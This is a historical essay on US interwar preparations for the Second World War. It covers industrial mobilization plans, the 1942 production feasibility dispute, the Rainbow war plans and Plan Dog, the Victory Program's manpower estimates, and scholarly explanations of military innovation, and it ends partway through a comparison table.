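*Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (Gropman, 1996) describes the system that grew from the act. The Assistant Secretary set up a Planning Branch in 1921, and for more than a decade it was the only office working on industrial mobilization. The Army and Navy Munitions Board, created in 1922 to coordinate the two services' needs, had no budget and did little until a reorganization in 1932. The board then took over the industrial plans and began to list the raw materials that might run short.

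The Army Industrial College opened in 1924 with nine students and a five-month course. Its founders thought the government had left too much to businessmen like Baruch in 1918, and they hoped to train officers who could direct the war industries themselves. Hugh Johnson, a former general who had worked on mobilization in the First World War, wrote that most of the instructors "never even ran a peanut stand", though he still thought some officers should know the basics. The college had trained about 1,000 officers by December 1941. Gropman reports that graduates made up at most 2 per cent of the 25,000 officers in wartime Army procurement, so at most about 500 of them worked in the field they had studied.

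The planners' largest task was to survey factories. Officers asked firms what they could make, how quickly and at what price, and had covered 30,000 firms by 1940. They also allotted plants among the supply branches so that the branches would not compete for the same plant, as they had in 1917.

The services could use educational orders to learn what a survey could not show, such as whether a locomotive maker could build a tank, which had about 4,500 different parts. An educational order was a small contract that let a commercial firm work out the tools and methods for making a weapon before it was needed in quantity. The 1920 act allowed such orders, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command, but Congress did not fund a regular programme until 1938.

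The General Staff had little respect for this work. Charles Summerall, the Army's chief of staff from 1926 to 1930, forbade his officers to cooperate with the Assistant Secretary's office and called its senior general a traitor. The staff therefore planned how many men to call up without finding out whether industry could equip them. In 1936 its supply section reported that the forces raised in the first month of a war could not get the aeroplanes, tanks, scout cars, anti-aircraft guns, searchlights, heavy machine guns, gas masks, radios, telephones and medical supplies they needed, but could get their other equipment.

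### Mobilization Day

The planners wrote two outlines in the early 1920s, then full Industrial Mobilization Plans in 1930, 1933, 1936 and 1939. Each plan began on Mobilization Day, or M-Day, which they expected to coincide with a declaration of war. They found it inconceivable that the United States would start mobilizing any earlier. Congress would then pass laws that the planners had already drafted, and new agencies would take control of the economy.

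| Plan | Who would direct the economy |
|---|---|
| 1930 | Four new agencies, for industry, conscription, labour and public relations, whose heads would sit in a war cabinet |
| 1933 | A War Industries Administration, with more central control |
| 1936 | A War Resources Administration, which would also do the other agencies' work until they were ready |
| 1939 | One Administrator of War Resources, whom all the other new agencies would assist |

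The plans were short, partly because Congress limited the number of General Staff officers in Washington to 93. The main text of the last plan ran to 18 pages, with more than 100 pages of annexes on matters such as fuel, labour and prices.

The planners never settled who would run the economy in the first weeks of a war. In 1934 they proposed lending officers from the Munitions Board to the new industrial agency while it formed, which would have put soldiers and sailors in charge. Baruch reviewed the 1936 plan and objected strongly to this arrangement. He also thought the plan neglected civilian needs.

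The planners also made enemies of the existing government departments by keeping them out of the work. They proposed no office to collect statistics, and they failed to allow for arming allies, although Allied orders had filled American factories in the First World War.

### The War Resources Board

In August 1939, three weeks before Germany invaded Poland, Roosevelt let the War Department appoint a War Resources Board to review the plan. Its chairman was Edward Stettinius of United States Steel. Louis Johnson, the Assistant Secretary of War, announced that in a war the board would become an agency like Baruch's. The board had no members from labour or farming, and both groups protested, as did many of Roosevelt's supporters.

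The board endorsed most of the plan. According to Landon-Lane and Rockoff's *The Paradox of Planning* (1996), the board also told Roosevelt that the country did not need to expand its capacity to make steel or aluminium. Both metals were in short supply three years later. Roosevelt dissolved the board in November 1939 and kept its report secret until after the war.

Roosevelt had several reasons to reject the plan. Critics already called it a scheme to drag the country into war and put the economy under military control. Congress would probably have refused the sweeping powers it required, and Roosevelt needed labour and farm votes. He may also have disliked giving anyone so much power. The historian Robert Cuff, whom Gropman quotes, thinks Roosevelt could not have supported the plan even if he had wanted to. The planners could have foreseen much of this. Baruch had told them in 1936 that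 military control was intolerable, and they knew that only a president could put the plan into effect.

### Rearming before the declaration of war

American industry began mobilizing without a formal M-Day, or mobilization day. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Roosevelt Builds the Arsenal* describes a White House meeting in November 1938 at which Roosevelt demanded a much larger air force and said he did not want to hear about ground forces. British and French orders then helped the aircraft industry expand. When Germany attacked France in 1940, Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft a year. In the second half of that year, Congress provided $10.5 billion for munitions contracts, nine times what the Army and Navy had spent in all of fiscal 1937.

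Many firms were reluctant to build war plants because the last war had left some of them with factories they could not use. The government let them write off the cost of new plants against tax over five years, and a federal lender offered them financing. Munitions production more than tripled between January and December 1941. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the United States had been mobilizing seriously for a year and a half.

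Roosevelt set up one agency after another to direct industrial mobilization. He could create the first without asking Congress because a 1916 law still authorized it.

| Agency | Began | How it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory Commission to the Council of National Defense | May 1940 | Seven advisers with no chairman and no power to give orders |
| Office of Production Management | January 1941 | Two heads, one from industry and one from labour; little control over civilian production |
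| Supply Priorities and Allocations Board | August 1941 | Its director gave orders to an office in which he was also a subordinate |
| War Production Board | January 1942 | One chairman with broad powers, who let the Army and Navy place their own contracts |
| Office of War Mobilization | May 1943 | Its director could settle disputes between agencies because Roosevelt backed him |

The early agencies often lacked basic information. Nobody told the Advisory Commission what types of aircraft or tanks the forces wanted, so it could not tell factories how to prepare.

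Officials also struggled to decide which orders should come first. They gave each contract a priority rating, and a factory had to finish its A-1 work before its A-2 work. But officials could be blamed if a contract they had rated low ran late, so they rated nearly every contract A-1. The government then divided A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later added higher ratings above those. The ratings determined which customers a supplier served first, but they did not increase the supply of metal, and nobody had checked whether there was enough for every contract with a high rating.

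The services' figures for raw materials were no help. The Munitions Board had estimated that an army of four million would need 25,000 tons of copper in the first two years of a war, but the real requirement was close to a million tons. The board had studied industrial mobilization for nearly twenty years but had apparently never calculated how much copper went into the weapons on its lists.

### The feasibility dispute of 1942

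Donald Nelson, a Sears executive who became chairman of the War Production Board, gave a three-man Planning Committee the job of anticipating problems. The economist Robert Nathan led the committee, and its research chief was Simon Kuznets, who had done much of the early work on measuring national income. The Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946) record its findings.

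The committee began with what the whole economy could produce, rather than adding up what the forces wanted. Its first analysis put national income for 1942 at $105 to $110 billion, with about $40 billion left for munitions and war construction after civilian needs and the forces' pay and food. For 1943, it estimated an income of about $125 billion, with $60 billion left for munitions and war construction. The forces' goals, which had grown out of Roosevelt's 1941 request for an estimate of what victory would take, were far higher.

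| Year and date of estimate | Stated goal | What the economists thought possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1942, in March 1942 | $62 billion | $40 billion |
| 1943, in March 1942 | $110 billion | $60 billion |
| 1943, in October 1942 | $97 billion | $75 billion |

The March goal for 1943 was 88 per cent of the entire income the committee expected, and pay and food for the forces would have taken most of the rest. Nathan also pointed out that the goals for 1942, with pay included, came to $75 billion, an average of $6.25 billion a month. Spending was $2.5 billion in January, so it would have had to reach about $10 billion a month by December.

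An impossible goal could reduce output, although Nelson had said in February that the country should try to meet the higher figures. Suppose a tank needs one ton of steel for its hull and one for its engine, and 120 tons are available. A sensible schedule gives 60 tanks. If the Army orders 100 and the engine makers get to the steel first, they may build 80 engines and leave enough steel for only 40 hulls. The Army then gets 40 tanks and 40 spare engines. HistoryNet mentions real cases of aircraft without spark plugs and warships without watertight hatches. New factories made the problem worse because they used steel that existing factories needed.

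In March the committee recommended cutting the 1942 goals by about a third and stopping most contracts for new plants. Stacy May, the board's chief statistician, suggested leaving aircraft and merchant ships alone, reducing the Army's weapons and ammunition from $15.6 billion to $9.2 billion, and halving general construction.

The dispute came to a head after Kuznets completed a longer analysis that summer. Brehon Somervell, the general in charge of Army supply, replied that it should be hidden from thoughtful men, a phrase Jim Lacey adapted for the title of his book on the affair. The Hoover Institution's review of the book, *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, explains that an invasion of Europe in 1943 depended on whether the Army's goals could be met. Somervell objected that the Army would have to recalculate its whole programme, although he admitted that it would probably meet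 the 1942 goals about three months late. Thomas Blaisdell, a member of the committee, pointed out that Somervell was thereby admitting the goals were too high.

Kuznets offered the Army a way to compromise by suggesting a three-month delay in the production schedule, which he said would have the same effect as a cut and might meet less resistance. On 19 October Nelson told the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the services, that industry could produce about $75 billion in 1943, and asked which deliveries they would rather postpone into 1944. Aircraft, merchant ships and aid to allies would take $49 billion, so everything else had to shrink from $48 billion to $26 billion. In November the Joint Chiefs cut the programme to about $80 billion, with much of the reduction coming from the ground army. Edelstein's *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001) treats the dispute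 as a key step in deciding how large the armed forces would be.

The economists were much closer to the truth than the services. The country produced a little over $30 billion of finished munitions in 1942 and nearly $60 billion in 1943. These totals leave out construction, so they are not exactly comparable with the forecasts, but they are far below the March goals. Even the sceptics could be too hopeful. May doubted that factories could build more than 112,000 aircraft in 1943, when the official goal was 125,000. They built about 86,000, though many were heavy bombers, and May himself had questioned using a simple count.

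Planners in the 1930s could have compared the total cost of a war programme with the size of the economy, but they never did so in their plans. The comparison required no secret information, because Kuznets was already publishing estimates of national income and the planners had a survey of factories.

### Sharing out the metal

In November 1942 the War Production Board announced the Controlled Materials Plan for dividing up steel, copper and aluminium. The Army, the Navy and other major users told the board how much they needed. The board compared the total with the expected supply and gave each user a fixed amount, so the Army had to give up something else if it wanted more tanks. The users divided their amounts among their main contractors, who passed shares on to their own suppliers. An order for metal now had to carry an allotment number, which worked like a ration ticket.

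Landon-Lane and Rockoff dispute the view, held by many historians, that this plan was the turning point of American war production. The plan became compulsory only in July 1943, a few months before munitions output peaked. They argue that the earlier delays came mainly from the time it takes to build factories, and compare the mobilization to the California gold rush of 1849, in which people moved quickly to where the money was. Their point about timing is strong, but it does not show that rationing was useless, since the announcement may have led some buyers to plan more carefully before the rules took effect.

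The prewar planners deserve only limited credit for the plan. Ferdinand Eberstadt, who designed it, came from the Munitions Board, but he was an investment banker who had joined the board during the emergency. The Planning Committee recommended a similar method in September 1942 and noted that Britain and Germany had both adopted it after trying priority ratings.

### How much the planning helped

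The services used some of the interwar work. In July 1940 Congress let them negotiate contracts instead of always taking the lowest bid, as the planners had long recommended. The Munitions Board set priorities for military contracts during 1942. More than 90 per cent of the Army's negotiated contracts for weapons and ammunition went to firms that officers had surveyed.

That last figure is weak evidence that the surveys helped, because a list of 30,000 firms must have included most of the large manufacturers, which would have won most of the contracts anyway. It would be more useful to know whether surveyed plants began production sooner than others, or made the items officers had assigned to them.

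Roosevelt had rejected both the plan and its authors, and the civilian agencies seem to have used the surveys very little. A month after Pearl Harbor, William Knudsen of the Office of Production Management met car manufacturers and went through a list of weapons. "We want to know if you can make them or want to try", he said of machine guns. This story comes from Bruce Catton, an official who became a sharp critic of the agencies and may have chosen an unflattering moment. But Nelson also wrote that the early agencies failed to use the Industrial College's research and experience.

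Historians disagree about the value of the whole effort. *Preparing for the Next War* (2025), a blog essay, criticizes the early official histories for praising the plans with little analysis. Marvin Kreidberg and Merton Henry, who wrote the Army's history of mobilization in 1955, listed the plans' faults but thought the work had taught the services a great deal about industry. Gropman is harsher, calling the plans superficial and saying the planners were wrong to believe that the next mobilization would run efficiently. Cuff gives the organization chart more credit, because by 1943 Roosevelt had returned to something like it after "years of wasted administrative motion". Devine recommends the interwar planners as a model for today's Army.

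The Office of War Mobilization did resemble the single authority in the plans, as Cuff says, but Baruch had been calling for one since 1918, so Roosevelt did not need the Munitions Board to give him the idea. The country was better prepared in 1941 than in 1917, mostly because of the orders and new factories of 1940 and 1941, which the planners had assumed would come only after a declaration of war.

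If Landon-Lane and Rockoff are right that construction time caused most of the delay, planners could help most by shortening it. Educational orders did this directly, because a firm that had made a few hundred shells or one tank already knew which tools to buy. They were also among the cheapest parts of the system, but Congress began to fund them properly only about a year before the war in Europe.

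## Revising war plans when the enemies multiplied

The last version of War Plan Orange, which the Army and Navy finished in 1938, still covered only a war between the United States and Japan. A war with Japan alone was becoming unlikely. Germany, Italy and Japan had joined the Anti-Comintern Pact, Japan was conquering much of China, and Germany took Austria that March. If the American fleet sailed for the western Pacific, it would leave the Atlantic open to Germany and Italy.

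The rest of the color plans were even less useful. *The War Plans Division*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, says that planners before 1939 had to assume the United States would defend itself alone. It calls every color plan except Orange virtually meaningless as strategy, because the imagined wars bore so little relation to real alliances, and says the plans were useful mainly as training for the officers who wrote them.

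American planners studied a war against Britain and Japan together, called Red-Orange, and saw that the United States could not take the offensive in both oceans. *The Beginnings of Pacific Strategy* says they chose to seek a decision in the Atlantic first, because the stronger enemy was there and the most vital parts of the United States were in the northeast. The country would accept humiliating losses in the Pacific, and Japan might then negotiate rather than face the United States alone. The Joint Board never adopted a Red-Orange plan, but the study turned out to be good practice because the same reasoning applied when Germany took Britain's place.

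Students at the Army War College came closer to foreseeing the real war. From 1934 on, according to the historian Henry Gole, they studied wars in which the United States fought beside allies against a coalition. These were school exercises with no authority, and it is hard to prove that any of them shaped a later plan. But many graduates went on to the General Staff, so by 1938 the Army had some officers who were used to planning with allies in mind.

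The Navy took the first practical step in December 1937, when it sent its director of war plans, Captain Royal Ingersoll, to London after Japanese aircraft sank the American gunboat *Panay* in China. According to *Europe Versus the Pacific*, another chapter of the Army's history, the British told him that a war with Germany and Italy would leave them few ships for Asia. The two navies could help each other if the Americans watched the Pacific and the British held the Atlantic.

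### The five Rainbow plans

In November 1938, after the Munich agreement, the Joint Board asked its planners what the United States should do if Germany, Italy and Japan threatened it at once. They took almost six months to answer. They thought Germany and Italy would act in the Americas only if Britain and France were neutral or beaten, and they recommended staying on the defensive in the Pacific. Since they could not tell which countries would be fighting, they proposed several plans instead of one. The Joint Board agreed, and in June 1939 it defined five situations and named the plans Rainbow.

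In all five, the planners assumed a hostile coalition and put the defence of the Western Hemisphere first.

| Plan | Major allies | Main enemy and area | Pacific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow 1 | None | Any attacker, from Greenland to the bulge of Brazil | Defensive |
| Rainbow 2 | Britain and France | Japan, in the western Pacific | Immediate offensive |
| Rainbow 3 | None | Japan, in the western Pacific | Early offensive from Hawaii |
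| Rainbow 4 | None | Germany and Italy, in all of the Americas and the eastern Atlantic | Defensive at first |
| Rainbow 5 | Britain and France | Germany and Italy, in Africa or Europe | Defensive at first |

The planners finished Rainbow 1 first, in August 1939, because the country had to be secure at home before it could carry out any of the other Rainbow plans. Rainbow 3 was close to the old Orange plan. Rainbow 5 came closest to the war the United States eventually fought, but nobody knew that in 1939, and it was not an early priority.

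### The fall of France

When war broke out in Europe, Rainbow 2 seemed to fit best, since Britain and France were holding Germany and the Americans could deal with Japan. The Army's planners wrote four drafts that winter. They could not settle the plan without knowing what the British, French and Dutch meant to do in Asia, so in April 1940 they asked for talks. That month the Joint Board ranked Rainbow 2 first and Rainbow 4 last, and scheduled no work on Rainbow 4.

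Germany attacked in the west on 10 May. By the end of the month the planners had put Rainbow 2 aside and completed Rainbow 4, in which the United States had to defend the whole hemisphere after Britain and France had lost. They worried most about the British and French fleets. The planners thought that if Germany and Italy captured both fleets, the two powers could match the US Navy within about six months. The United States would need at least that long to raise an army, so the planners made the loss of either fleet the signal to mobilize.

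On 17 June Brigadier General George Strong, the head of the War Plans Division, proposed immediate mobilization and no further commitments of material aid to the Allies, whose early defeat he expected. George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, and Admiral Harold Stark, the Chief of Naval Operations, approved this in principle, but Roosevelt did not. He told them to assume that Britain would still be fighting in six months, and to send aid if a small amount might be enough to help it survive.

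Roosevelt was right about Britain and his military advisers were wrong, although neither side had much evidence in June. The advisers' caution was also flawed regardless of the evidence, because cutting off aid would have made the defeat they feared more likely. In August Strong went to London with an Air Corps general to see for himself. After a month, both men were greatly impressed by British confidence and air defences.

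### Stark's four options

On 12 November 1940, a week after Roosevelt won a third term, Stark completed his best-known memorandum, the Navy Department's *Plan Dog Memo* (1940). He explained that he could not plan properly until the government decided where it would fight and for what purpose. He offered four options, lettered A to D, and recommended D, which was "Dog" in the services' spelling alphabet.

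| Option | Course | Main drawback, in Stark's view | Nearest Rainbow plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Defend the hemisphere and make no major effort overseas | Little influence on the war in Europe | 1 and 4 |
| B | Attack Japan with British and Dutch help, and defend in the Atlantic | Less aid for Britain until Japan was beaten | 2, or 3 with allies |
| C | Send the strongest possible help to both Europe and Asia | Two major wars at once, with no real offensive in either | None |
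| D | Attack in the Atlantic beside Britain, and defend in the Pacific | Japan might take the Philippines and dominate the region | 5 |

Stark wrote that if Britain won decisively, the United States could win everywhere, but if Britain lost, the United States might "not win anywhere". He thought the British were too optimistic about their chances. In his view, bombing and blockade might conceivably defeat Germany, but only a victory on land was certain to, and Britain had too few men to win one. The United States would therefore probably have to send large air and land forces to Europe or Africa.

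A war against Japan would make this impossible. Stark expected the Orange plan to take several years and the country's full strength. If the islands on the way were well defended, even the first stage would need 25,000 thoroughly trained troops, with 50,000 more in reserve, and the services would need months to prepare them. The captured atolls could not be defended without the fleet nearby. If a crisis then forced the fleet to move to the Atlantic, the Americans would have to evacuate the islands or lose the men on them. Stark also distrusted plans for a limited war with Japan, because the public might demand a bigger effort after a defeat.

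The memorandum is strongest on what would happen if Britain collapsed anyway. Under option B, the United States would have to break off its war with Japan and shift its forces to the Atlantic. Under option D, its forces would already be concentrated there, and it might hold bases in Africa from which to protect South America. Stark warned that victory in Europe was uncertain and that Americans might refuse to support a large land campaign there. He recommended following option A until the country entered the war, and preparing a full joint plan with at least the outlines of some alternatives.

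Winston Churchill liked Stark's memorandum but disagreed with its view of the army that Britain would need. In a December 1940 message, now in the State Department's files, he assured Roosevelt that Britain would not ask for a large American expeditionary army even if the United States became its ally, because "Shipping, not men, is the limiting factor". He had good reason to ask only for what Roosevelt could give at the time. Stark was right that an army would be needed, though shipping did limit it, as Churchill had predicted.

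### The staff talks and Rainbow 5

British officers came to Washington in January 1941 and held fourteen meetings with the Americans in two months. The American delegates had instructions not to "entrust our national future to British direction". Both sides quickly agreed to defeat Germany first, but they disagreed about Singapore. The British considered it essential to holding their empire together and wanted American ships to help defend it. The Americans thought this would be "a strategic error of incalculable magnitude". In the end the two sides agreed that each country would look after its own special interests in Asia, which for the Americans meant the Philippines.

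The final report, ABC-1, combined British and American ideas about how to beat Germany. The British hoped to wear Germany down with blockade, bombing and small attacks before landing an army, while the Americans wanted to concentrate forces against it as early as possible. The report did not settle how long the wearing down should last.

The planners needed only another month to turn ABC-1 into a new Rainbow 5, which no longer listed France as a major ally. The plan stated aims and tasks but described few operations, because one Army planner thought it useless to predict the circumstances in which they would take place. Roosevelt read both documents but did not approve them, because the British government had not yet approved ABC-1. He asked to see them again if war came. Marshall reasoned that the President had not disapproved them, and the Army went ahead.

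The United States put Germany first after Pearl Harbor, but it did not stay on the defensive in the Pacific for long. Marines landed on Guadalcanal in August 1942, three months before American troops landed in North Africa.

### The Victory Program

Rainbow 5 did not specify how large an army the country would need. In July 1941 Roosevelt asked the War and Navy Departments how much the United States would have to produce to defeat its possible enemies, and their answer became known as the Victory Program. Major Albert Wedemeyer of the War Plans Division, who had spent two years at the German army's war college, prepared the Army's part. Kirkpatrick (1990), in *An Unknown Future and a Doubtful Present*, describes how he completed it in about ninety days.

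To estimate how much equipment the Army would need, Wedemeyer had to know its size, which depended on what it was for. No one could give him an official statement of the country's war aims, so he wrote one himself, and the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, approved it. In estimating the enemy's strength, he expected Germany to hold Russia as far as a line from the White Sea through Moscow to the Volga by July 1942, and to need another year to profit from the conquest. He assumed that the Soviet Union would be "substantially impotent militarily" in Europe by July 1943, the earliest date he thought American forces could have the equipment they needed.

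The Axis would then have about 400 divisions in and around Europe, and the Allies about 100. Attackers normally hoped to outnumber defenders two to one, so the Allies would have to raise about 700 more divisions, or some 22 million men. Wedemeyer concluded that this would wreck their economies, so he started from the number of men the United States could spare. He decided from a study of earlier wars that a country could put about a tenth of its people in uniform without serious damage. That meant at most 14 million of 140 million Americans, and more probably about 12 million. The Navy wanted 4 million, and most of the rest could go to the Army and its air forces.

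| Subject | Estimate of September 1941 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Almost powerless in Europe by July 1943 | Pushing the German army back from that month |
| Army, with air forces | 8,795,658 | 8,157,386 in March 1945 |
| All divisions | 215 | 90 |
| Armoured divisions | 61 | 16 |
| Mechanized divisions | 61 | 0 |
| Infantry divisions | 54 | 66 |
| Mountain, cavalry and airborne divisions | 21 | 8 |

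The planned types add up to only 197 divisions, because Wedemeyer assigned the rest to defending the hemisphere and American possessions, or left them to be formed later from separate battalions.

### Why the total was close and the divisions were not

The estimate of the Army's total strength was only 8 per cent too high. Kirkpatrick points out that this accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because Wedemeyer had estimated how many men the country could spare, and the Army then fought in a way that used about that many. The forecast about the Soviet Union hardly affected the total, so even a large error in that forecast would not have made the total much less accurate.

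Wedemeyer calculated the number of divisions using the General Staff's rule that each division of 15,000 men needed another 15,000 to support it. This might have suited the Army of 1918, which had one vehicle for every 37 soldiers. By 1945 it had one for every 4.3, and it needed mechanics, drivers and fuel depots to keep them moving. Counting men at home, the Army actually needed about 60,000 men for each division. Under the rule, 6.45 million men would form 215 divisions, but at 60,000 each they would form only about 107, which accounts for most of the error.

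Even the old ratio did not fit all of Wedemeyer's plan. He put 142 of his divisions in a reserve to be called up as needed and allowed 3 million men for it, or about 21,000 per division, including the reserve's separate artillery, tank and anti-aircraft units.

The mix of divisions was wrong for other reasons. Wedemeyer had watched German tanks win in 1940 and wanted an army built around tanks, but American factories also had to supply the Allies. The Army later calculated that the equipment sent abroad would have been enough for about 101 American divisions. Armoured and mechanized divisions also took up far more room on ships than infantry divisions, and ships were scarce, as Churchill had warned. Wedemeyer later admitted that so many vehicles would have jammed the roads.

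He also made no allowance for replacing casualties, although an infantry division's regiments could lose the equivalent of their full strength in three months of heavy fighting. His request for a huge force of anti-aircraft and anti-tank units was another mistake, but it happened to help when the infantry ran short in 1944, because commanders in Europe found replacements in the units they did not need.

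Ninety divisions were just enough. The last new ones left the United States in February 1945, and no more were being formed. The Army's ground forces command described the result as "winning by the skin of the teeth". Ninety were enough largely because the Soviet army was fighting most of the German army. If Wedemeyer's forecast about the Soviet Union had come true, the United States would probably have needed many more divisions than it could raise.

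Kirkpatrick seems too generous in calling the plan a blueprint for both the mobilization and the way the country fought. Stark and the staff talks had already settled the strategy, and the Army that fought in 1944 was quite different from the one Wedemeyer planned. Kirkpatrick also relied on long interviews with Wedemeyer, who commented on the draft, so the account of what Wedemeyer achieved as a major comes partly from Wedemeyer himself. The plan did give the War Department, which had been working from scattered requests, a large, definite figure from which to calculate equipment. Wedemeyer's colleagues began to correct that figure almost at once.

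### What made revision possible

The planners could switch to Rainbow 4 in May 1940, though it had been their lowest priority, because they had already defined the situation it was for and could build on the finished Rainbow 1. Stark likewise chose mostly among courses that the Joint Board had described the year before.

Each Rainbow plan also began by stating who the allies were, which made that assumption easier to notice and replace than if nobody had written it down. When France surrendered, it was obvious that Rainbow 2 and Rainbow 5 no longer matched the facts. After Britain survived, the planners could bring Rainbow 5 back and change its list of allies.

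The staffs were small but used to the work, and they learned to criticize it. While Wedemeyer was writing, his chief had a group of experienced colleagues, known as the "murder committee", check every draft for mistakes. The War Plans Division then made this its normal practice. The committee evidently missed the error in the ratio of support troops, perhaps because the ratio was a standard planning figure.

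The planners could not tell from any of this which situation would arise. Roosevelt had to guess whether Britain would survive. The United States then had almost eighteen months between the fall of France and Pearl Harbor to revise its plans, time that Poland and France did not have.

### The Philippine commitment

Every revision kept the promise to defend the Philippines. In 1939 the planners recommended reinforcing Hawaii, Alaska and Panama but not the Philippines, apparently because they expected to lose the islands. Under Rainbow 5 the United States would accept that loss. Wedemeyer had served in the Philippines twice and thought they could not be defended with the resources the country was willing to commit. He still gave them a garrison of about 25,000 men and proposed adding artillery and a few other units, because the government could not simply abandon the Filipinos.

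The planners knowingly carried over the commitment to the Philippines, which they had no power to cancel, as had been the case under War Plan Orange. Because the mission had stayed in the plans, the War Department could try to hold the whole archipelago in 1941 without reopening the decision to defeat Germany first.

Roosevelt had treated the Navy differently, ruling in January 1941 that the commander of the small Asiatic Fleet, based in the Philippines, could withdraw whenever he thought it necessary. When Japan attacked, most of the fleet's surface ships went south to the Dutch East Indies, while the garrison stayed in the Philippines.

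## How to tell good planning from bad before the war

A minister dividing up a defence budget in 1935 had to judge which officers were preparing well before a war tested them. He could look at their plans, exercises and schools, and at how they treated colleagues who disagreed. Since the 1980s, political scientists and historians have offered four main explanations of why some forces prepared better than others, and he would have looked for different evidence depending on which one he accepted.

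### Four explanations

Barry Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), applies two theories to interwar Britain, France and Germany. Organization theory predicts that armed forces left alone will mostly carry on as before, while balance of power theory predicts that a government that feels threatened will make them change. Posen finds the second more useful. According to Small Wars Journal, he concludes that civilian leaders largely drive innovation from the top. Griffin (2017), in *Military Innovation Studies*, adds that in Posen's account these civilians work with "mavericks" inside the service. The minister should therefore have asked how frightened his colleagues were and whether they would overrule the generals.

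British air defence fits this explanation. Ministers feared the Luftwaffe, and Murray says they put fighters ahead of bombers largely against the RAF's advice. But Hugh Dowding had already set the specifications for the Hurricane and Spitfire, so ministers were backing work begun inside the RAF. The US Marines fit the explanation badly. Few politicians in the 1920s feared Japan enough to pay for a landing force, but the Marines worked on landings anyway, partly because they feared Congress.

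Small Wars Journal (2025) summarizes Stephen Rosen's *Winning the Next War* (1991) as arguing that peacetime innovation happens when senior officers redefine how their service will fight and open paths to promotion for younger officers who take up the new methods. Rosen argued that such innovation owes little to civilians or to intelligence about enemies, and is no harder when money is short.

The history of American naval aviation supports both Rosen's argument and Posen's. William Moffett ran the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics from 1921 until his death in 1933. In that time aviators gained the sole right to command carriers, so a young flier could hope to command a ship, and some senior officers, including William Halsey, learned to fly in order to qualify. But the rule came from the Morrow Board, a government inquiry into aviation, and Moffett had secured the support of leading Republican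 politicians.

The American bomber theorists are a harder case for Rosen. They had a new idea of how to win. Although the Army gave talented officers no preference in promotion, the Air Corps gave teaching posts at its Tactical School to believers such as Harold George and Haywood Hansell, who later held high commands. The Air Corps changed much as Rosen would expect, but its new doctrine failed over Schweinfurt. Rosen explains why a service changes, but the minister could not have used that explanation to judge whether the change was good.

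Elizabeth Kier's *Imagining war* (1997) looks at how politicians set limits, such as the length of conscription, and how officers' shared beliefs shape their response. The French left distrusted a professional army and wanted short service, and the generals responded with the methodical battle. Germany also began with one-year service when it restored conscription in 1935, but its officers kept planning fast attacks. The comparison is imperfect because Germany had a core of long-serving professionals and soon lengthened the term to two years.

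The US Navy is harder to explain this way. Most of its senior officers expected battleships to decide a war, yet it developed carriers. Kier's supporters could answer that the Navy also had a habit of frank argument after exercises. But an analyst who knows the result can always find some part of a culture that matches it. Griffin notes that Kier first gives culture independent causal power and then qualifies the claim. Porch (2000), in *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*, objects that the Allies lost because they carried out their doctrines badly, whatever the doctrines' merits. In the French case, doctrine and execution are hard to separate, because the doctrine made it difficult to react to a surprise.

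Murray, Allan Millett and Barry Watts, who all contributed to a large study of interwar innovation for the Pentagon, suggest that the minister also look for a specific military problem, honest experiments and serious officer education. Murray contrasts forces that had a definite opponent, such as the German army, the US Navy and Fighter Command, with Bomber Command and the US Army Air Corps, which planned against a generic one. He says officers at the Naval War College tested ideas to the point of failure.

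The French army had a definite enemy and a war college it took seriously, and it still lost. Murray replies that the high command dictated the curriculum, and that the college studied only those battles of 1918 that supported the doctrine of methodical battle. In 1936 Maurice Gamelin ordered officers to get approval before publishing any article or book. One of them, André Beaufre, recalled that "a profound silence reigned until the awakening of 1940". Murray's reply is convincing, but it narrows the original claim, because it implies that a college helps only if its students are free to conclude that the army is wrong. A college's prospectus doesn't show whether they have that freedom.

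Griffin complains that scholars rarely treat these explanations as rivals and prefer to add to one another's work. Murray and his colleagues seem the most useful for judging a plan in advance, because they ask how good the evidence behind a change is, while the others mostly explain why the change happened.

### What the cases cannot settle

Only about a dozen interwar cases are well studied, and the same ones appear in book after book. Five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways, so most combinations never occurred in these cases, and several explanations can fit the ones that did. Scholars have also chosen a particular kind of case. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, point out that a review of 60 military innovations, drawn from 73 books and articles, does not mention electricity, even though it changed signalling, gunnery, submarines and factories.

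Everyone rating these cases also knows how they ended. Murray (2014), in *US naval strategy and Japan*, writes that German innovation intrigued him in the early 1980s, and that nearly 30 years later the American record impresses him far more. He had no doubt learned a great deal in between, but such a large change in one expert's view means the ratings are clearly judgments rather than measurements.

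Winning is also a poor test of planning. The Strategy Bridge's *Were the French Really Doomed to Defeat in 1940?* observes that German tactical skill could only delay the overwhelming force of a larger enemy. France ended the war on the winning side although it had not planned well for 1940.

Material superiority may explain much of the American success. According to *Patterns of military innovation in the interwar period* (2012), Chester Nimitz had seventeen fleet carriers, six fast battleships and more than 800 other vessels by 1944. A fleet of that size would probably have beaten Japan even with mediocre doctrine. A lack of industry can also hold back an innovative military. Ding and Dafoe note that Russian forces pioneered electronic countermeasures in battle in 1904, but the country's electrical industry was too weak to take full advantage of the technology.

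Comparing preparations within a single country reduces this problem. The RAF rehearsed interception for four years but hardly tested whether its bombers could find a town at night, although the same industry and Treasury supported both. The US Navy tested carriers repeatedly but almost never fired a live torpedo. In both services, the tested method worked much better than the other at the start of the war. The comparison is imperfect because defending one's own territory is easier to rehearse than attacking someone else's, but national wealth cannot explain the difference.

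### The main cases side by side

The table rates eleven preparations on features that a well-placed observer could have seen before the war. A test counts only if a bad result was possible and officers would have had to notice it. A preparation is reversible if planners could drop it without losing a large force or starting again from nothing.

| Preparation | Specific opponent | Tests that could fail | Assumptions revised | Useful in several futures | Reversible | Result |
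|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fleet for War Plan Orange | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Sound outline, some wrong weapons |
| US carriers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Worked |
| US Marine landings | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Worked, with costly gaps |
| British air defence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Worked by day |
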